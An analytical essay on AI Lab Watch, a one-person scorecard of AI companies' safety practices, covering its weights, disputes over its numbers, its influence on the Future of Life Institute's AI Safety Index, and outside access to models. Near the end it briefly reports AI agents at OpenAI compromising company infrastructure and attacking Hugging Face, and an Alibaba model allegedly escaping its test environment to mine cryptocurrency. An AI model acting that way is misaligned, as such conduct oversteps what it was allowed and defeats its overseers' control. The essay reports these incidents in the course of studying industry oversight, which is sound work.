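Even the leading companies score low on security, and their published plans explain why. RAND, a research organisation, defines security levels for AI companies from SL1 to SL5, with SL5 meant to withstand the most capable states. In a 2025 post on AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman finds that companies plan for only about SL3 or SL4 when their AI becomes powerful. DeepMind's framework goes no higher than SL4, which it only recommends. OpenAI's current standard is vague and sounds to Stein-Perlman like SL2 or slightly better. Only Anthropic says it ultimately wants to keep out states, but it has published no detailed plan for doing so. Shortly before its current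 standard took effect, it also added an exception for insiders who can request access to systems that handle the model weights.

Stein-Perlman doesn't think a company should move to SL5 alone, since the slowdown would let less careful rivals overtake it. The category therefore measures preparation. A company can lose nearly all the points for lacking a credible way to become secure in time, even if it has done nothing Stein-Perlman would call reckless today.

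The risk assessment scores need more caution because they count most toward the total. In AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, also from 2025, Stein-Perlman examines how OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic use test results to argue that their models are safe. The companies usually report the results without explaining why they show that a model is safe, or what result would change their minds. They also tend to underestimate their models' abilities by testing them badly, for instance by withholding tools or allowing only one attempt. DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated it to allow for several attempts and got about 0.72. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's cybersecurity tests with better methods, the model's score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Meta's tests had not shown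 that the model was safe, although it turned out not to be dangerous.

Anthropic's 44%, the highest score on the site, is consistent with these faults because it leaves more than half the points unearned. But a good part of that score comes from assessments whose conclusions the scorer mostly doesn't accept.

### Testing the weights

If all seven categories counted equally, Anthropic would have 25.6%, DeepMind 20.1% and OpenAI 15.4%, so the order would stay the same. Moving all of misuse's weight to security, as someone who agreed with the August post might want, would change the scores even less, giving Anthropic 26.4% and DeepMind 21.2%. OpenAI can't rank above Anthropic under any weights because Anthropic scores higher in every category.

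DeepMind could overtake Anthropic, because it leads on scheming, security and planning. With the present weights, its average lead across those three is 5.2 points, while Anthropic's average lead across the other four is 13.9. If *w* is the combined weight of DeepMind's three and each group keeps its internal proportions, the companies tie when

5.2 × *w* = 13.9 × (1 − *w*),

which gives *w* ≈ 0.73. The three categories now make up 39% of the total, so they would have to rise to about 73%.

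Raising the weight of planning alone would have the same effect with a smaller increase. DeepMind leads in planning by 12 points, and the two companies would tie if the category's weight rose from 6% to about 39% while the others shrank in proportion. That is still a large increase, but someone who thinks a company's plan for AGI matters most could defend it. Second place is less secure, since OpenAI would pass DeepMind if the weight of sharing information on risks rose from 8% to about 23%, a plausible weight for a site meant to hold companies to account.

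None of this tests the scores themselves. Stein-Perlman calls both the scores and the weights "largely judgment calls". Anthropic would tie with DeepMind if its score in every category were about 31% too high, so that its 68 for research should have been 52 and its 44 for risk assessment 34. One person chose the criteria, set the weights and awarded the points, and had written in *Asks for Anthropic* that Anthropic was the best frontier lab on safety. That opinion may well have come from the same evidence as the scores, but changing the weights would not reveal a general leaning toward Anthropic. A second person scoring the same documents independently could have revealed it.

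### The dispute over the numbers

In the scorecard's announcement, Stein-Perlman wrote "I don't feel great about the numbers" and described the scorecard as mostly a collection of information. Hatfield-Dodds, who worked for the company in first place and so had no obvious reason to dislike the result, asked why the site then had so many numbers and seemed to focus on scores more than on information.

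Stein-Perlman answered that the numbers were much better than nothing and than any existing substitute. Stein-Perlman said they contained a lot of real information that a more cautious presentation would lose, and knew of no good way to make them less prominent without losing their value. LessWrong user habryka, who had done some of the design, defended the numbers as a guide to the content. Without them, habryka argued, visitors would face a huge amount of prose. With the table, they can see where companies differ most or where a score is unusually high or low. Another reader found being able to go from a cell to the details useful, but took a moment to work out how.

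Anders Lindström liked the breakdown by company but thought it silly to base a score on guesswork. When other readers marked their disagreement, Lindström asked them what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% meant, but nobody in the thread replied.

The site's design implies that a percentage is the share of available points, after weighting, that a company has earned for a list of actions Stein-Perlman thinks would improve safety. A company with 100% would have full marks for everything on the list, which Stein-Perlman says is not exhaustive. The figure is not a probability that the company's AI is safe, and a company with 40% has not necessarily removed twice as much risk as one with 20%. Very different records can produce the same total. A company with full marks for risk assessment, safety research and information sharing would get 49% even if it scored zero for scheming, misuse, security and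 planning.

habryka's defence works well for the cells. A visitor who sees 68% for Anthropic's research and 3% for its security knows which to read about first. But four or five rough grades would do that job as well, without suggesting that anyone can tell 3% from 5%. The defence doesn't extend to the overall score, which guides visitors to nothing in particular and depends on every judgement in the table at once. Stein-Perlman could have kept the grid and left out the bottom line. The cost would have been publicity, since a ranking is easier to repeat than a grid.

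### First place and safety

Anthropic's lead over its rivals is fairly robust, but it scores only 27% overall. It scores 3% each for scheming and security, which Stein-Perlman considers critical. These scores measure preparation for future systems, so they don't show that the models of July 2025 were dangerous, but they give little reason for confidence about later ones.

In the discussion of *Asks for Anthropic*, one commenter granted that Anthropic was better than OpenAI but asked whether that was the right standard. In the commenter's view, a company should have to show that its systems won't cause a catastrophe before it builds them. Stein-Perlman replied that it was a mistake to judge a company in isolation, because less careful companies would keep building powerful AI if Anthropic stopped, and that it was probably better for Anthropic to take part than not.

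The disagreement is about whether others would carry on at the same pace, and whether Anthropic's participation speeds them up. The scorecard has no criterion for either. Its ranking can help an engineer choose among these companies, but not decide whether to work at one in the first place.

Companies' own comparisons with rivals can also weaken safety. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks refer to risk relative to their competitors' models. Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks let them lower their precautions, under certain conditions, if a rival has a similarly capable model with weaker precautions. The reasoning is that one more similar model adds little to the total risk.

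Williams and colleagues give several reasons to doubt this. A company can't easily measure a rival's model or see all of its precautions, and may wrongly conclude that the rival's precautions are weaker. Some harms grow with the number of users, so a second poorly protected model adds to them. People can also combine models with different strengths. And if each company accepts a small increase in risk because another has done so, the increases add up. They note that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor had killed more passengers.

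In such a decline, scores on AI Lab Watch would fall because its criteria don't depend on what rivals do, but the ranking might not change. Companies have already retreated from commitments. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, the Future of Life Institute praised Anthropic's evaluations and transparency but urged it to reverse its retreat from earlier commitments to pause. To maintain an absolute standard, Stein-Perlman's post on security proposes that each company say publicly what protection it would consider appropriate if it had no competitors, admit when it falls short, and call for an agreement that would make this protection feasible for all of them.

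## Publishing, influence and upkeep

When a reader of the launch announcement assumed that AI Lab Watch was meant to put pressure on AI companies, Stein-Perlman replied that attracting public attention had been part of the original goal, but that some weeks before launch it had become clear the site wouldn't do so. Stein-Perlman launched it anyway, "without a sharp object-level goal", largely to collect feedback on whether to continue and what to aim for.

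Another reader, Yanni Kyriacos, suggested adding a simple, shareable version, like the guides that an Australian animal-advocacy group publishes before elections. Stein-Perlman thought that simplicity wouldn't be enough. A scorecard for the public would also need more widely acceptable criteria, the backing of a credible organisation, and scores from recognised experts, ideally following a set process. AI Lab Watch would have had little attention even with a thousand times more, so Stein-Perlman thought it better to wait for a project designed for the purpose, and expected one soon. Kyriacos couldn't tell whether this expectation came from inside information or wishful thinking. It proved correct seven months later, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published its first AI Safety Index.

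### Commitments and investigations

Much of what AI Lab Watch published was reference material for people who already followed AI companies closely. In an AI Lab Watch post at the end of May 2024, Stein-Perlman announced a page listing the companies' commitments. He called the page, which has no connection to the scorecard, the best in the site's resources section.

The announcement also addresses precautions that would be costly and ineffective if only one company took them. It proposes that a company can promise to take such a precaution once it has assurance that all other frontier companies will too, and explain how it could get that assurance. This would have given the scorecard a way to handle coordination, since a company can make a conditional promise on its own.

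By 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, provided that several well-resourced companies in several countries stopped together on verifiable terms. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the proposals don't settle what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide. The proposals include the condition that Stein-Perlman recommended but leave out most of the explanation.

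Stein-Perlman used the site's blog to investigate particular claims. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, from May 2024, corrected a common belief that the evaluation group METR regularly tested models before release. METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 in the first half of 2023, but seemed to have had no special access since. Companies mostly reported red-teaming instead, with each outside expert typically spending about 10 hours on a model. Stein-Perlman estimated that about 10,000 hours of work go into a proper suite of evaluations.

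The first version of the post left out Google DeepMind's outside testing of Gemini 1.5 Pro. After Mary Phuong pointed out the omission, Stein-Perlman apologised and edited the post. Anthropic had said that working with METR took significant science and engineering support. A commenter who knew the arrangement gave more ordinary reasons, saying that Anthropic was rebuilding its deployment systems and that both organisations were growing so fast that their contacts kept changing. The commenter proposed that whenever ten people at a company can use a model, at least one person at METR should have access too.

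AI Lab Watch published *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* a day after that post. The Trust elects some of Anthropic's directors and was due to gain the power to elect a majority by 2027. Stein-Perlman found that a supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent, and that Anthropic had not said how large that supermajority had to be. This was the reason for the worry about Google and Amazon. Stein-Perlman wanted Anthropic to publish the Trust agreement, or at least let an auditor read it and report on it.

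The title drew more objections than the finding. One commenter would call the Trust powerless only if investors could block it trivially, for instance by a simple majority, and thought this less than 5% likely. Another suggested that the Trust might be strong and that Anthropic might be keeping quiet to avoid worrying investors. Stein-Perlman doubted this because Anthropic sometimes boasted about the Trust's independence. Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic told Stein-Perlman that he expected the company to publish more about its governance.

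More details about the Trust did become public. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a supermajority of investors can terminate it. In October the company filed Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which US law requires before a company offers its shares to the public. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads it as showing that the founders have a special class of share that lets them, together with employees, overrule the Trust, and that the Trust will run the company once enough founders have left. This supports Stein-Perlman's concern about overrides better than it supports the word "powerless". The filing isn't evidence that the post changed Anthropic's behaviour, because a company going public has to describe who controls it.

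In 2025 Stein-Perlman turned to the companies' safety tests and announced a second website, AI Safety Claims Analysis, in *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*. The June post on the same subject found that test reports mostly don't support the companies' conclusions. For example, OpenAI said its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. Its model o3 did well on one of four biology tests and matched or beat human experts on the other three. AI Lab Watch notes that OpenAI did not explain why it still thought the model lacked the dangerous capability.

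Companies rarely disputed such criticism in public. xAI had not replied a week after Stein-Perlman called its new safety framework "dreadful", according to Reletter's listing of the newsletter, *AI Lab Watch*. One commenter on the Trust post had often asked people at Anthropic to clarify its commitments, and each time they said they could not speak for the company.

### Influence

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* provides the clearest evidence that others used the work. The July 2025 edition lists AI Lab Watch and AI Safety Claims Analysis among the most comprehensive of the projects that "inspire and complement the AI Safety Index". The institute also incorporated AI Lab Watch's tracker of published safety research, and did so again in 2026, when it added newer research and companies that Stein-Perlman had not covered.

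The Index uses the tracker for only one of its 33 indicators for 2025. That indicator is one of four in a domain called existential safety, and the Index gives its six domains equal weight. If a reviewer also weighted the four indicators equally, research output would determine about 4% (¼ × ⅙) of a company's overall grade. The institute took a collection of information, which is what Stein-Perlman had described as the scorecard's main value. It does not list AI Lab Watch's scores among the material it incorporated.

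In other respects the Index is close to the public scorecard that Stein-Perlman had predicted. The institute's staff collect public evidence and send each company a survey. Independent experts, six in 2025 and seven in 2026, then use this evidence to give each company a letter grade in the domains they know, deciding for themselves how much each indicator matters. The criteria go well beyond extreme risks and include privacy, watermarking and, since 2026, military use. Governance is a separate domain, and the Index also covers lobbying, which readers had wanted AI Lab Watch to score. The institute says it wants to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards".

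| Company | Index, July 2025 | Index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C (2.10) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C− (1.76) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D (1.06) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | F (0.62) | D− (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | not graded | D− (0.87) |
| xAI | D (1.23) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | F (0.37) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | not graded | F (0.33) |

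The scores run from 0 to 4.3. A company seems to get a letter grade only when its average reaches the value of that letter, so in 2026 Anthropic missed a B− by 0.04 and OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02. Letter grades hide some false precision, but they also let a tiny difference in average change a company's grade. The 2026 edition had 37 indicators, and no company got better than a D+ for existential safety.

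The Index got press coverage, which AI Lab Watch had not expected for itself. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the new grades and the panel's complaint that four leading companies had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause. But the Index isn't neutral either. Its indicators include whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe. A company that manages risk well but disagrees with that call would lose credit.

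In July 2025 both scorecards ranked Anthropic first, but AI Lab Watch put DeepMind second and the Index put OpenAI second, largely because they counted different things. The Index credited OpenAI with, among other things, being the only company to publish its whistleblowing policy. In existential safety, the domain closest to Stein-Perlman's concerns, the Index gave DeepMind a D− and OpenAI an F.

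Some similarities between the two projects are poor evidence of influence. One of the Index's reviewers complained in 2025 that companies usually leave out the reasoning that links a test to a risk. Stein-Perlman had written nearly the same thing a month earlier. The reviewer may have read his post, but could also have noticed the gap in the same reports. The general idea of rating AI companies wasn't new either. Stanford researchers had published an index of AI companies' transparency in October 2023, and a commenter at AI Lab Watch's launch mentioned that the nonprofit SaferAI had planned to open its own ratings site that same month. The Index later relied more on SaferAI's work than on Stein-Perlman's.

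A study from August 2025 also resembles AI Lab Watch. It used 30 indicators to score 16 companies on their commitments to the White House. The average was 53% and OpenAI got 83%, according to *Lab Behavior & Industry*, an online overview of how AI companies behave. OpenAI had scored 17% on AI Lab Watch a month earlier. The two figures are compatible because the study measured companies against their own promises, while Stein-Perlman measured them against what he thought they should do. For example, the White House commitments include red-teaming, which a company could arrange without giving anyone the deeper access that AI Lab Watch had asked for.

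It is also hard to show that the site changed what companies did. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* (2026) lists evaluations that METR has since carried out in partnership with developers, on models including OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini (April 2025), GPT-5 (August 2025) and Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026). Stein-Perlman had called for roughly this in May 2024, but nearly every expert in the 2023 survey had supported third-party audits, and governments were asking for outside testing too. The corrections that Hatfield-Dodds and Phuong offered show that people read the site carefully, but those corrections changed only what the site said about the companies.

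### One person's upkeep

At launch, Stein-Perlman was spending most of his working time on the project and promised to keep it up to date. According to a later notice on the home page, he was no longer maintaining the site as of September 2025 and might return to it or hand it to someone else. In its July 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute still dated the last update to 15 September 2025, so apparently nobody had taken over by then.

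Stein-Perlman did not give a reason in the notice. According to one profile, Stein-Perlman now does prioritisation research for longtermist philanthropy, or giving meant to improve the long-run future. According to a second, the work is about donation opportunities. The posts listed under Stein-Perlman's name fit this, with one in October 2025 on how political donations can harm a donor's career and one in December on donation taxes. Stein-Perlman may have stopped because of the new work, or may have taken it up after deciding to stop.

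The scorecard had 49 category scores, one for each of seven companies in seven categories, and each summarised several criteria. The scores went out of date quickly. The last version of the home page preserves 35 later scores, from five categories, and 13 of them differ from those of 13 July 2025, about two months before the final update. xAI's score for risk assessment rose from 1% to 6% after it published its first safety framework and model card. DeepMind's score for safety research fell from 56% to 52%. Stein-Perlman also maintained the commitments page, the research tracker, the second website and a newsletter, and had another long report to read whenever a new model came out.

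The Index instead comes out about twice a year, and each edition has a cut-off date for evidence. The 2025 edition included a notice that it did not cover xAI's release of Grok 4 or OpenAI's decision to sign the EU's code of practice. A dated edition remains accurate as of its date, but readers expect a live website to be current. A list of commitments last updated in September 2025, for example, doesn't show which pledges companies weakened in 2026.

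An organisation can also replace people. Yoshua Bengio left the Index's panel in 2025 because of other commitments, and another reviewer paused because of a family emergency. Dylan Hadfield-Menell joined that year and Robert Trager the next, and the Index continued. AI Lab Watch would be harder to hand over because its scores and weights were largely one person's judgement. A successor could update the facts from public documents, but would have to guess how Stein-Perlman would have scored them or start again.

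### What outsiders can't see

More staff would not have supplied the missing information. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice, can't verify what companies report, and has to assume that their official statements are true. It does not grade how well companies protect their model weights, because they rarely publish this information. AI Lab Watch did grade security and gave companies almost no points for it, but that doesn't show how secure the weights are either. The institute's survey fills some gaps, but only five of the nine companies answered it in 2026.

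In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave outside evaluators a different kind of access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto their reports. In November, OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These four organizations publish independently, but each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

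Earlier in 2026, AI agents at OpenAI compromised some of the company's infrastructure and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI let a small outside team investigate. In an online discussion that Stein-Perlman joined, one participant complained that the team could examine only one week of activity and answer only seven set questions, and had no access to the model responsible for 95% of the activity. Another participant still considered the disclosure a great success. When an Alibaba model allegedly escaped its test environment and began mining cryptocurrency, the company had published only a few sentences about it in a long research paper.

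METR's review of Anthropic's risk report, published on 20 October 2026, is the best example so far of what closer access can add. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

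METR had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, and they led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outside scorer could have criticised the published argument, as Stein-Perlman did with earlier reports, but could not have learned this. The Index has an indicator for monitoring models during internal use, and a reviewer who relied on Anthropic's public evidence would probably have graded the company too generously on it.
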